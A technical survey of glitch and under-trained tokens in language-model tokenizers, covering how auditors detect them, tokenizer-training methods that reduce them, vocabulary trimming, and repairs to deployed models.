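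An auditor could first encode the complete request with the published tokenizer and confirm that the suspect appears as one token. If the provider reports the number of input tokens, the auditor can check the result against it. The list that the model is asked to copy should also contain healthy strings of similar length and appearance, because a model that changes those too is bad at the task in general. The auditor should switch off tools, since a model that copies the list by running a program may get the right answer without having to write the token itself.

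Each test needs several runs, even at temperature 0. Li and colleagues ran theirs five times. Few providers give the probability of a chosen token, so the auditor usually has to count correct answers, and applying the 1% rule this way takes many runs. A model that produces the right string 1% of the time at temperature 1 still has a 5% chance of giving no correct answer in 300 runs. For most purposes, it is enough to report that the model failed, say, 9 times out of 10.

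The control is also weaker because a closed model normally accepts only text, and its tokenizer will join the pieces again. The auditor has to change the text slightly instead, for example by adding a space or hyphen, and make the same change to healthy strings. In *GlitchPatch*, a model asked about "fortawesome", a single token, described a game about building forts. When the name had a space in the middle, the model correctly described a library of icons. This suggests a token fault, but the space may also have made the name easier to recognise.

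Ready-made tests may use outdated token lists. The security scanner garak includes a test that asks a model to repeat known glitch tokens and requires only prompt access. Its list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and other strings from GPT-2's vocabulary. A newer model with a different tokenizer would probably split most of these into ordinary tokens, so passing the test would be little evidence that the model's own vocabulary is free of glitch tokens.

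### "See the below" and Claude Opus 5

The introduction to *GlitchPatch* cites Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. Its source is a LessWrong post by Hruss, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. The prompt in the post was "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. Claude often responded with text that looked like someone else's message, such as a personal question or part of a conversation.

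Hruss first thought that Claude was revealing other users' prompts, then decided that it was continuing an unfinished prompt. The prompt introduces some text, but none follows. A base model would write the missing text, and Claude appeared to do the same. When Hruss asked about the strange text, Claude consistently attributed it to the user.

The details fit this explanation better than they fit a bad token. "See", "the" and "below" are very common words, so their tokens are unlikely to be under-trained. The model also understood the words, since a request to see the mathematical proof below produced a proof, and one about a story produced a story. The behaviour did not occur when the wording suggested an attached file. Hruss saw the same behaviour in the older Claude Opus 4.8, and one reply reported it in Claude Fable.

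Other users had mixed results. One got the effect about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. Reasoning settings seemed to affect the results, and some users suspected that Anthropic had already fixed the problem on the website. One person replied that the model was confusing the user's part of the conversation with its own.

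A user who had been unable to reproduce the effect succeeded after changing the type of dash. This could still point to a token, since the change would have altered the token IDs, but a different dash can also make the text look more like the start of a quoted document. To check, an auditor could ask Claude to copy the phrase and each type of dash inside a list of ordinary strings. If it copies them correctly, as seems likely, the fault lies in how the model handles an incomplete message, and a search for bad vocabulary entries would not find it.

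## Building a cleaner vocabulary before training

Before the main training run, a team can still change the tokenizer, which takes much less work than repairing the finished model. It can choose what text to train the tokenizer on, how BPE selects merges, and which tokens to keep.

### Preparing the text

*Fishing for Magikarp* recommends processing the tokenizer's training text, the model's training text and live input in the same way. The safest way to do this is to run all three through the same code. The team has to decide how to handle, for example, carriage returns and conversation markers that appear as plain text in web pages or user messages.

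Another choice is Unicode normalisation, which replaces equivalent characters with one standard form. *MUTANT*, which describes a tokenizer for English, code and 22 Indian languages, found that a form called NFKC slightly but consistently reduced the number of tokens. However, NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", so a team that trains on mathematics may prefer a milder form. As with carriage returns, normalising the model's training text but not the tokenizer's would leave untrained tokens in the vocabulary.

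Filtering should come before BPE training. Cleaning only the model's training data can leave spam tokens in the vocabulary that are under-trained because the model rarely sees them. Cleaning the whole collection first, then drawing both the tokenizer's and the model's training data from it, avoids this. For web pages, *MUTANT* identified the language, removed near-duplicates, HTML remnants and boilerplate, and checked that the text was in the expected script. *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) also removed social-media sharing buttons, navigation text and repeated adjacent lines.

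The sample used to train the tokenizer should have the same mix of text as the model's training data, with extra weight for any text the model will see more than once. The team should also shuffle the documents before sampling, since files sorted by date or topic can skew a sample taken from the beginning.

A multilingual team may want to give small languages extra weight in the tokenizer's training data so that text in those languages takes fewer tokens. But if the model's training data doesn't give them the same weight, the additional tokens will get few training examples. *MUTANT* also reports that training a tokenizer for each script and combining the vocabularies mostly worked worse than training one tokenizer on a balanced mix. Assamese, for instance, took 2.32 tokens per word with the combined vocabulary and 1.85 with the single tokenizer.

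The sample also has to be large enough. In *MUTANT*, the average number of tokens per word fell from 2.42 with 1 GB of text to 1.91 with 5 GB, and hardly changed with larger samples, up to 50 GB. About two thirds of the improvement came from one language, Santali, where the average fell from 13 tokens per word to fewer than 5.

Even after compression plateaus, a larger sample may reduce the number of junk tokens. Hayase and colleagues noticed that in tokenizers made with SentencePiece, a common software library, merges from about halfway down the list form groups sorted by length. The library uses length to break exact ties in frequency, so many later merges were chosen by tie-break. More text makes such ties less likely. A team can count the ties in its own training log and enlarge the sample if they are common.

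### Limiting the influence of one source

Removing duplicate documents doesn't help when a single file repeats the same string thousands of times. After tracing several StarCoder2 tokens to single files, Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much each document can add to a pair's count, but they did not test the idea. With a cap of K, the count would be

F_K = Σ_d min(n_d, K)

where n_d is the number of times the pair occurs in document *d*. Suppose one pair occurs 5,000 times in a single file and another occurs 10 times in each of 100 files. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair first, because it counts 5,000 against 1,000. With a cap of 10, the counts are 10 and 1,000.

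Chizhov and colleagues tested a related approach, Source-Attributed BPE, on program code. During training, it tracks how often each pair of tokens occurs and how many repositories and programming languages contain it. One version skips any pair with too few sources. This also blocks every longer token that BPE would have built from that pair, because a longer string cannot occur in more repositories than its parts.

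A second version needs no minimum. It chooses the pair with the highest F · log R, so a pair found in only one repository scores zero, however often it occurs there. A pair that occurs 600 times across 200 repositories scores about 3,180.

The researchers trained a small language model with each tokenizer and checked the most suspicious 2% of its tokens with the magikarp software. They measured compression on code from repositories created after the training data was collected.

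| Rule for choosing a merge | Confirmed under-trained, of 646 tested | Bytes per token on new code |
|---|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 3.623 |
| F, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 3.623 |
| F · log(R + 1) | 202 | 3.641 |
| F · log R | 72 | 3.643 |
| F · log R · L | 44 | 3.642 |

Scoring with log(R + 1) or log R gives nearly the same result for pairs found in many repositories, but only log R gives a score of zero to pairs found in just one. Switching from log(R + 1) to log R reduced the number of confirmed bad tokens from 202 to 72, which suggests that many of the 202 came from single repositories. The best rule left 44, most of them probably word fragments such as "TEGER" and "FTWARE".

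Almost every token tested in the ordinary vocabulary failed, so there were probably more bad ones outside the top 2%. A separate test supports this. The researchers could remove about 2,000 of the most suspicious tokens from that vocabulary without worsening compression on new code, whereas removing as few as 100 from the improved vocabularies made compression worse.

The benefit may be smaller for a commercial tokenizer because the researchers' small sample of files gave each project far more influence than it would have in a large sample. The models had about 100 million parameters, too few for useful programming tests. The method also needs extra memory to record the sources of every pair.

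Nobody has shown how well the method works on ordinary text, although Chizhov and colleagues suggest using documents or books as sources. Requiring each pair to appear in a strict minimum number of sources could then penalise small languages, as noted earlier. Weighting pairs by the logarithm of their source count is gentler, since a pair found on 2,000 sites gets only about 2.5 times the weight of an equally frequent pair found on 20.

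### Removing fragments during training

Source limits don't remove leftovers such as " practition", because the full words occur in many sources. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, address these with a method called Picky BPE. When it merges tokens *x* and *y*, it calculates how much of *x* the merge uses up:

IoS(x) = (occurrences of the pair x + y) / (occurrences of x)

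The method makes the same calculation for *y*. If a token's result reaches a threshold T, the method removes that token from the vocabulary, which makes room for a later merge.

Suppose a corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times and "hugs" 5 times, T is 0.9, and the single letters are protected. The first merge creates "ug", which occurs 20 times. The second joins "h" and "ug" in 15 places, so the value for "ug" is 15/20 = 0.75 and the token stays. The third joins "p" with the remaining 5 copies of "ug", so the value rises to 5/5 = 1 and "ug" is removed. The merge that creates "hugs" uses only 5 of the 15 copies of "hug", so "hug" stays.

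A lower threshold removes more tokens but can remove some too early. With T = 0.7, the method would remove "ug" after the second merge and split "pug" back into three letters. A removed token can return if it is frequent enough to be chosen for a later merge. For example, training may remove "he" after forming "the" and later restore "he".

The finished tokenizer must replay both removals and merges in their original order, so a standard BPE program must be modified to run it. In a comparison by Chizhov and colleagues, an available implementation took about 135 times as long as ordinary BPE to process the same code, although much of that gap may come from the software rather than the method.

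In an English–German vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, Picky BPE removed 160 tokens at T = 0.9 and 805 at T = 0.6. The removed tokens included fragments such as " Chicag" and "omenclature", and their replacements included whole words such as " renovated". Most of the removed tokens had short vectors in a translation model, which suggests under-training, but the researchers did not confirm this with prompts.

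### Hiding fragments and reusing their places

Pruned BPE, which Shao presented in August 2026, keeps the fragments inside the tokenizer but never passes them to the model. It first trains an ordinary BPE vocabulary of the planned size. It then counts how often each token remains after all the merges and hides those below a minimum count. Training continues until there are enough frequent tokens to replace the hidden ones.

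Suppose the vocabulary for the small corpus has room for only eight entries: the five letters and the first three merges, "ug", "hug" and "pug". The word "hugs" then takes two tokens, "hug" and "s", and the whole corpus takes 25. But "ug" never appears in the tokenized corpus, so Pruned BPE hides it and gives its place to the next candidate, "hugs". The vocabulary still has eight entries, and the corpus now takes 20 tokens.

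The tokenizer still uses "ug" to build the longer words. If "ug" is left over after merging, as when someone types it alone, the tokenizer splits it into "u" and "g" before passing the IDs to the model. The encoding software needs a small change to do this, and it also has to store the merge order separately from the token IDs.

Shao tested vocabularies of about 8,000 to 18,000 tokens on mostly English and Chinese text. The strictest setting hid tokens whose remaining count was less than 40% of the last ordinary merge's count when BPE created that merge. It hid 2.2% to 2.9% of the learned tokens. Examples include the first two characters of the Chinese name for Spain, the fragment "vironment", and the bytes 83 BD, which end the common characters 能 and 都.

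The new vocabularies shortened the encoded text by 0.22% to 0.36%. The gain was similar when Shao tested a tokenizer on text it had not been trained on. To check whether the gain came from the encoding procedure, Shao also encoded text with an algorithm that finds the smallest possible number of tokens for a given vocabulary. The gain remained, so the new entries were more useful. For comparison, adding 2,000 tokens to an ordinary vocabulary shortened the encoded text by about 1.5% to 3.8%.

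Shao did not train a language model, so the effect on glitch tokens is unknown. Hiding a fragment guarantees that the model never receives it, but the token that replaces it can still be bad. For example, a website's name passes the frequency test if the site repeats it often enough. Pruned BPE therefore also needs clean data and a way to limit the influence of any single source.

### Multi-word tokens

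A team can fill the end of a vocabulary with common phrases instead of filtering out the weak tokens that would otherwise be there. The *MUTANT* tokenizer learns its first 180,000 tokens with ordinary BPE, then allows the last 20,000 to span multiple words, such as "in the morning". It doesn't allow tokens to cross sentence boundaries, because those tokens could make the model's output unstable.

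In the comparison with ordinary BPE, the developers took up to 400 of the tokens closest to the unused dummy entries and counted how many came from the last 20,000 places in the vocabulary. The multi-word version had far fewer than ordinary BPE.

*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes another method that joins whole words, but does so throughout training. At a vocabulary size of 131,072, 31.3% of its merges joined words, and its rarest tokens appeared more often than those of ordinary BPE. In Chizhov and colleagues' test on program code, however, it needed about 2% more tokens than ordinary BPE to encode new repositories, possibly because it had learned phrases specific to the training projects.

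Filtering also matters more when tokens can span multiple words. If the tokenizer doesn't split text at spaces, a repeated English slogan can become a single token, as Chinese slogans did in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

### The Unigram alternative

Unigram avoids merge leftovers. It starts with a large list of candidate tokens and assigns each a probability. The probability of a split is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and training repeatedly drops the candidates whose removal least reduces the probability of the text. Once "hug", "pug" and "hugs" are on the list, Unigram can drop "ug" because every word can be split without it.

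Avoiding fragments by using Unigram makes compression worse. With a vocabulary of 32,768, Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues found that Unigram used 14.3% more tokens than BPE for English and 12.4% more for German. Unigram vocabularies can also contain other useless entries. On code from 18 programming languages, Chizhov and colleagues found that new repositories used only 76% of Unigram's vocabulary, compared with 89% of BPE's. More than 5,000 Unigram tokens were single Chinese characters or emoji. *Fishing for Magikarp* covers only BPE models, so it gives no comparable count of under-trained tokens for Unigram.

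### What cleaning gains

The benefits are clearest for under-trained tokens, and mostly small for compression and model quality.

| Method | Tokens needed for the same text, compared with ordinary BPE | Under-trained tokens | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-Attributed BPE (best rule) | 0.5% fewer on new code | 44 confirmed, down from 640 | Not tested |
| Picky BPE | 0.3–1.1% fewer in English and German, 0.3% more on code | Fewer likely cases, judged by vector length | Translation equal or slightly better with small vocabularies |
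| Pruned BPE | 0.2–0.4% fewer | Not tested | Not tested |
| *MUTANT* | About 16% fewer in English | Fewer likely cases, judged by vector direction | About equal to a model with Llama 4's tokenizer |

Picky BPE's result on code shows that a fix has to target the cause of the unused tokens. It left slightly more of the vocabulary unused on new repositories than ordinary BPE did, presumably because project names were a bigger problem in code than word fragments.

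The translation results are mixed. For German to Estonian with small vocabularies, Picky BPE raised the score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 0.516 to 0.520. For English to German with 65,536 tokens, the score rose at two thresholds and fell at the other two. The researchers acknowledge that they did not improve performance with a large vocabulary.

*MUTANT* also found little difference in test scores. Two models with 1 billion parameters, one with the new tokenizer and one with Llama 4's, both averaged 0.279 on English tests. On tests in Indian languages, they averaged 0.394 and 0.388, respectively. The tokenizers differ in much more than their multi-word entries, so these scores don't isolate the effect of those entries. The multi-word stage also saved tokens unevenly, and averaged over all the languages and code in the test, it barely changed the number of tokens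 per word.

Deleting rare tokens without replacing them can make tokenization worse. Both *BPE Gets Picky* and *Pruned BPE* cite a 2024 translation study by Cognetta and colleagues, which found that such deletion brought no consistent improvement. In some of the study's experiments, it made the text more than 13% longer in tokens.

Removing useless tokens would reduce model size only modestly. Using the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen models, Sun and colleagues estimated that a vocabulary with 10% useless tokens would waste 2.6% of the parameters in a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 0.5% in a 32-billion-parameter one. For a large model, the main reason to clean the vocabulary is therefore to prevent errors on unusual strings.

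### Release checklist

Land and Bartolo recommend looking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before the main one. Chizhov and colleagues provide a useful guide to the size of such a run. They trained each of their 12-layer test models on 15.7 billion tokens with two graphics processors, keeping three dummy tokens out of the data for reference.

Vector length can be misleading after such a short run. With the weight decay and learning rate used for those models, the input vector of an unseen token in an untied model would lose only about 9% of its length. Distance from the dummy tokens' output vectors is probably a better measure. The short run will also flag some tokens that would be fine after full training. A token that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 16 times in the short run but about 10,000 times in a run of 10 trillion tokens. The team should check each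 suspect against its expected count in the full training data.

1. Put a page of awkward text through the processing for the tokenizer, the model and live input, and compare the results byte by byte.
2. Filter and deduplicate the full collection, then sample the tokenizer's text with the model's weights.
3. Train the tokenizer with a limit on single sources, and record how many merges it skipped and how many won only by a tie-break.
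4. Convert every token to text and back, compare the fast and slow versions, and test whether users can enter special markers.
5. Read the longest tokens in each script and those that come mainly from one source.
6. Count all tokens in the model's processed training data, and investigate any that are rare or absent.
7. Add a few dummy tokens, train a small model, and rank the vocabulary by its weights.
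8. Prompt the small model to repeat the top suspects, along with some common tokens to check that it can do the task.
9. Correct the data or settings, retrain the tokenizer and repeat the checks.
10. Freeze the tokenizer, and publish it with the library version and a list of deliberately unused entries.

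## Removing or bypassing entries in a trained model

Once a model is trained, replacing its tokenizer usually requires a lot of further training. A team can still delete individual entries or keep them out of the model's input. Deletion is risky because a bad token may be a step in building a good one.

In a small corpus that repeats the words "hug", "pug" and "hugs", for example, the token "ug" never appears in the tokenized text. But without it, the tokenizer can't build any of the three words as a single token, so the corpus takes 65 single-letter tokens instead of 20 whole-word tokens.

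### Deleting the merge rules of glitch tokens

*GlitchPatch* reports the same effect in real vocabularies. The researchers listed every token that had failed a repetition, spelling or length task in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the merge rule that creates each of these tokens and left the other rules in their original order. They re-encoded every vocabulary entry and repeated the tests.

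| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before deletion | 17.17% of vocabulary | 11.86% of vocabulary |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch tokens after deletion | 18.91% of vocabulary | 12.74% of vocabulary |

The glitch rate rose because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens. In Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

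For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also forms it as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", which the model handles correctly. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the test.

The researchers also deleted the rules for the pieces of each glitch token, and then the rules for the pieces of those pieces. The share of glitch tokens fixed fell to 33.14% and then rose to 37.84% in Llama, while in Qwen it rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. The share of normal tokens broken grew at each step in both models.

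These figures depend on the broad definition of a glitch token, which led the researchers to delete the rules for about a sixth of Llama's vocabulary. A team that deleted only a few hundred confirmed tokens would break far fewer words. It could also avoid the damage by keeping the rules and replacing any glitch tokens in the finished sequence with their two pieces. This replacement fixed about two fifths of the glitch tokens, and it leaves "Infrastructure" as a single token. *GlitchPatch*'s own repair method searches for better replacements than these two pieces.

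### Keeping the pieces of every useful token

Developers also delete vocabulary entries to make models smaller. A company that serves Thai and English speakers rarely needs Russian tokens. A common method is to encode a sample of the company's text, keep the tokens that appear and delete the rest. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) points out that this breaks BPE tokenizers, because it deletes fragments such as "ug" that never appear as tokens in the encoded sample but are needed to build other tokens.

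Singkul's solution, merge closure, puts those fragments back. The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Select the tokens written in the scripts that the users need. Always include Latin letters, digits, punctuation and special tokens.
2. Encode a sample of the users' text. Of the selected tokens, keep those that appear in it, plus all single characters and special tokens.
3. For each token kept, add the two pieces that its merge rule joins. Repeat this for the added pieces until there is nothing left to add.
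4. Delete all other tokens, along with every merge rule that uses or creates one of them.
5. Renumber the remaining tokens in their original order, and copy their rows into smaller embedding matrices.

In the small corpus, step 2 would drop "ug" and step 3 would restore it. Step 1 includes Latin letters because Thai text contains foreign names, web addresses and English words. When Singkul kept only Thai script, Thai text lost up to 6.6% of its tokens.

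Singkul rebuilt the Gemma, Qwen, Llama 3 and GPT-2 tokenizers for 22 languages, with and without step 3. Without step 3, a median of 828 of the tokens kept, or 5%, were unreachable, meaning the tokenizer could no longer produce them even though they still took up rows in the embedding matrices.

The usual check misses this problem because it counts only the tokens in new text whose rows were removed. For Qwen's tokenizer on German text, that check gave 2.4%, but the trimmed tokenizer failed to reproduce 7.1% of the original tokens. Step 3 reduced that 7.1% to 2.3%. Across all the tokenizers and languages, step 3 increased the number of rows kept by a median of 5.9%.

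Even with step 3, new text will contain some tokens that did not appear in the sample. Singkul estimates their share with the Good–Turing formula, a standard method for estimating how often unseen items will occur:

r = N₁ / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the encoded sample, and N₁ is the number of different removable tokens that appear exactly once. If a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 900 such tokens, about 0.9% of the tokens in new text should be missing from the trimmed vocabulary. The idea is that each of those 900 was nearly left out of the sample, so their number indicates how much is still missing from it.

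The estimate correctly placed the rate above or below a 1% limit in 297 of 300 tests, but it relies on new text resembling the sample. When Singkul tested the tokenizers on translated news and Wikipedia articles, the true rate was typically 1.7 times as high as on text from the original source.

The amount of text needed varies greatly between languages. To keep the rate below 1%, about 4,000 lines or fewer were typically enough for Hindi, Korean and Thai, while French needed about 20,000 and English web text about 190,000. Vocabularies contain far more Latin-script tokens than Thai ones, so a small English sample misses many tokens that appear in later text.

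Singkul tested six models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters in 11 languages, without retraining them. In the 68 cases where the estimate was below 1%, trimming removed a median of 89.7% of the vocabulary. Bits per character, a measure of prediction error that allows for different token lengths, rose by at most 2%. In the other 54 cases, the median increase was 3.4%, and the largest was 23.3%, for English with only 4,000 lines of sample text.

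Merge closure can remove junk tokens that no useful token depends on, such as a gambling slogan absent from the sample. But if "Infrastructure" stays, "rastructure" has to stay too, because the tokenizer builds the longer token from it. The tokenizer can then still pass "rastructure" to the model when someone mistypes the longer word.

### Removing tokens from the top down

Purason and colleagues avoid creating unreachable tokens by controlling the order of deletion. Their method, leaf-based pruning, treats the merge rules as a tree and removes only leaves, the tokens that no other token is built from. It never removes the basic bytes or characters.

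The program first counts how often each token occurs in a sample of the text that the model needs to handle. It then removes the rarest leaf, adds that leaf's count to the counts of its two pieces, and checks whether either piece has become a leaf. It repeats this until it has removed as many tokens as the user wants.

In the small corpus, the leaves are "pug" and "hugs", which each occur 5 times. The program breaks the tie by ID number and removes "pug", which becomes "p" and "ug". The corpus now takes 25 tokens. The program then removes "hugs", which makes "hug" a leaf with a count of 15. It can remove "ug" only after removing "hug".

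Leaf-based pruning therefore removes the leftover fragment only after the other three merged tokens. This makes it a poor way to remove fragments but a good way to remove whole branches of the vocabulary, such as words in a language the users don't need.

One study pruned Llama 3's tokenizer for Estonian and English, then refilled it with Estonian tokens. When 32,000 tokens were replaced, removing the rarest first regardless of the merge tree left 2,309 tokens in the new vocabulary unreachable through merges. Leaf-based pruning left none, because it also removed Llama 3's existing unreachable tokens, which it treats as leaves from the start.

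In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, they removed up to 80,000 of about 128,000 tokens without noticeably reducing performance on Estonian and English tasks. Translation was more sensitive to pruning than the other tasks. The result doesn't apply to the languages whose tokens they removed. In Singkul's trimmed tokenizers, text in deleted scripts took up to 7.2 times as many tokens as before.

A team can also reuse the freed rows. Purason and colleagues replaced 16,000 tokens in two smaller Llama 3.2 models and continued training them on Estonian and English. Estonian text then took about 40% fewer tokens, which reduced training time by 26%. Most scores were similar to those of models trained with the original tokenizer. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse at translating into Estonian. Its score on an Estonian reading test also fell from 52.9% to 48.7%, though the margins of error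 on that test overlap.

### Splitting fragments after encoding

LiteToken, Sun and colleagues' method for leftover fragments, keeps all the merge rules. It uses the frequency ratio and neighbour entropy described earlier to select fragments, then removes them from the model's input after the tokenizer finishes merging. "Infrastructure" would therefore form as usual, and LiteToken would split "rastructure" only if it remained a separate token. Shao's Pruned BPE does much the same for a vocabulary that no model has been trained on yet.

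When the tokenizer produces a fragment on the removal list, LiteToken undoes the merge that created it and keeps undoing merges until none of the pieces is on the list. It then applies the permitted merge rules again, which can produce a better split than the original. For example, the original tokenizer encodes " corruptions" as " cor" and "ruptions". LiteToken breaks "ruptions" into "ru", "ption" and "s", then merges " cor", "ru" and "ption" into " corruption", leaving "s" as a separate token.

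Some tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, can form the same token from different pairs of pieces. For these, LiteToken undoes whichever merge the tokenizer used in the given text.

The model must also stop writing the fragments, so LiteToken removes their output vectors. It doesn't rejoin tokens while the model is writing, because changing tokens already written would make the intermediate results the model has stored for them useless.

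Sun and colleagues tested LiteToken on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models without retraining. They chose 10,000 sentences, each containing at least one fragment, since other sentences would be unaffected. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error per token, changed by no more than about 0.5. For Qwen3 8B, the two values were 9.9 and 9.4. The comparison is imperfect because the two tokenizers divide the text differently, and shorter tokens can be easier to predict. In one test, LiteToken increased the average sentence length from 171.2 to 173.8 tokens.

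On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, scores fell slightly, from 0.833 to 0.829 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.806 to 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers then added errors to 10,000 questions so that words would break into fragments. For instance, the tokenizer may split "asssembly" into "ass" and the rare token "sembly". Qwen3 8B's score dropped by 1.78% with the original tokenizer and by 0.82% with LiteToken.

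The benefit is smaller than those two figures suggest. On the misspelled questions, LiteToken raised the score from 79.66 to 80.16 for the 8B model and from 83.12 to 83.30 for the 32B model. The reported drops imply that LiteToken also slightly lowered scores on the correctly spelled questions, which accounts for part of the smaller drop. The researchers also chose errors that produced tokens on LiteToken's removal list, so LiteToken would probably help less with typical typing errors.

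### Why models can read unusual splits

After any of these changes, the model sometimes receives a word as a sequence of tokens that the original tokenizer would never produce. *Broken Tokens?* tested how well models handle this by splitting every word in the prompts of 20 English benchmarks in unusual ways. The table shows the average share of normal performance that three chat models kept.

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
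|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models can do this partly because they learn how their tokens are spelled. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so learning the spellings helps a model relate them. *Broken Tokens?* cites earlier work that proposed this explanation. The explanation also suggests why splitting an under-trained token into common pieces can help, since the model has had more chances to learn how those pieces are spelled.

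Splitting text differently from the tokenizer's default can improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models responded differently to prompts with one token per character, writing garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". But they could still recognize the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated 90.8% of unusually split words correctly, compared with 92.0% for the chat version.

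Neither the base model nor the chat model could reliably distinguish an unusual token split from a real spelling mistake. The researchers therefore think that both models process the prompt as if it were full of typing errors. The base model continues in the same style, while the chat model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes. In their training experiments, this ability depended on a chat format that separated the user's message from the reply.

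A team that trims a base model's vocabulary for text or code completion should therefore check what the model writes as well as whether it understands the input. But trimming should have a much weaker effect than this experiment did, because it changes only a few words rather than all of them.

The tolerance also depends on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar experiment in 27 languages on six benchmarks. With random splits, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its average score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8%. With one token per character, Llama lost 41.0%.

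Languages that the tokenizer already split into many small pieces were generally more sensitive, while English was comparatively stable. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already split them almost into single characters, so there was little room to split them differently.

These results limit what a team can conclude from LiteToken, which Sun and colleagues tested only on English and only with ASCII tokens. A method that causes almost no harm in English could do more damage in another language, so the team should test each language separately. Fine-tuning may also make the model more tolerant of different splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on text split in several ways reduced the losses, and that using only English text also helped in other languages.

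### The memory cost of dead entries

Removing a small number of dead entries saves little memory in a large model. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has 1,000 dead entries, each with 4,096 numbers in both the input and output matrices:

1,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 8,192,000

This is about 0.1% of the model, or 16 MB at two bytes per number. The dead input rows take no computing time because the model never looks them up. The dead output rows take a little time because the model calculates a score for each one whenever it predicts a token.

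LiteToken's list for the Qwen tokenizer has 4,784 fragments. Removing these fragments would save roughly 0.5% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, based on Sun and colleagues' estimates of wasted parameters.

The vocabulary takes up a much larger share of a small model. According to Purason and colleagues, embeddings account for 170 million of the 270 million parameters in Gemma 3 270M, a model meant for phones and other small devices. Even in this model, the vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so removing 1,000 dead ones would save only about 0.24% of the parameters, and large savings require removing the entries for whole languages.

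Singkul calculated how much a Thai and English service could remove from several models' files. The third column gives the result of keeping all tokens in the two scripts, and the fourth gives the result of also using 15,000 lines of Thai text to choose among them.

| Model | File size | Removable by script | Removable with sample text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.54 GB | 21.9% | 55.4% |
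| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.50 GB | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.00 GB | 10.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.06 GB | 8.8% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.25 GB | 18.8% | 47.5% |

Gemma 4 E2B unusually has additional embedding tables for its individual layers. Together, its vocabulary tables hold 2.75 billion of its 5.12 billion parameters. Across the 1,244 models in Singkul's survey, the median saving by script was 4.4% for models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% for those with more than 8 billion.

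These percentages refer to file size, and the saving in working memory can be smaller. Some programs load input rows from disk only as needed, so unused rows take up storage but little memory. But the model has to read the whole output matrix for every token it generates.

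## Repairing glitch tokens in a deployed model

A company often cannot retrain a deployed model or replace its tokenizer, but it can intervene between the user's text and the model's answer. Anyone who controls the application can change the text. Whoever runs the model can also change the token IDs, weights, or activations.

### Changing the text

An application can check incoming text for known glitch tokens and rewrite the text before sending it to the model. This works even with a closed model, and some rewrites take almost no effort. For example, GPT-2's carriage return token is untrained, so an application can convert Windows line breaks to plain line feeds.

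Other rewrites change the request. Adding a space inside "fortawesome" gets the model to describe the right icon library, but code that uses the library needs the name without the space. An application can also replace an awkward string with a placeholder, such as "ITEM1", and restore the original in the answer. This works for copying and reformatting, but not for questions about the item, because the model receives only the placeholder.

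The filter should tokenize the text and check for the token's ID, because searching for a string such as "rastructure" would also catch every harmless "Infrastructure".

### Correcting the activations

GlitchProber detects glitch tokens and repairs them by changing values in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In models such as Llama 2, an MLP block computes two sets of values and multiplies them together, so one set (the gate) controls how much of the other passes through.

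The program first records neuron values for a sample of normal tokens and finds the neurons that are active for more than 99% of the sample and those that are inactive for all of it. When the input contains a known glitch token, the program adds a fixed amount to the values of the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive. It bases both adjustments on the average difference between normal and glitch tokens. In Llama 2, it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

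*GlitchProber* reports that this fixed an average of 50.06% of the tokens that had failed a repetition test in five models, all from early 2024 or before. The method applies the same two adjustments to every glitch token, so it can't supply a spelling that is missing from a token's input vector. The tokens it fixed presumably had usable vectors that the later layers processed incorrectly.

The repair also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning the whole model on 3,000 repetition exercises lowered the score to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

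### Editing embeddings or adding an adapter

GlitchEdit, by Tang and colleagues, changes a glitch token's embedding without training. The version tested in *GlitchPatch* mixes the token's vector with those of one to ten normal neighbours, trying proportions in steps of 0.1. It keeps the new vector only if the model then passes a set of tests.

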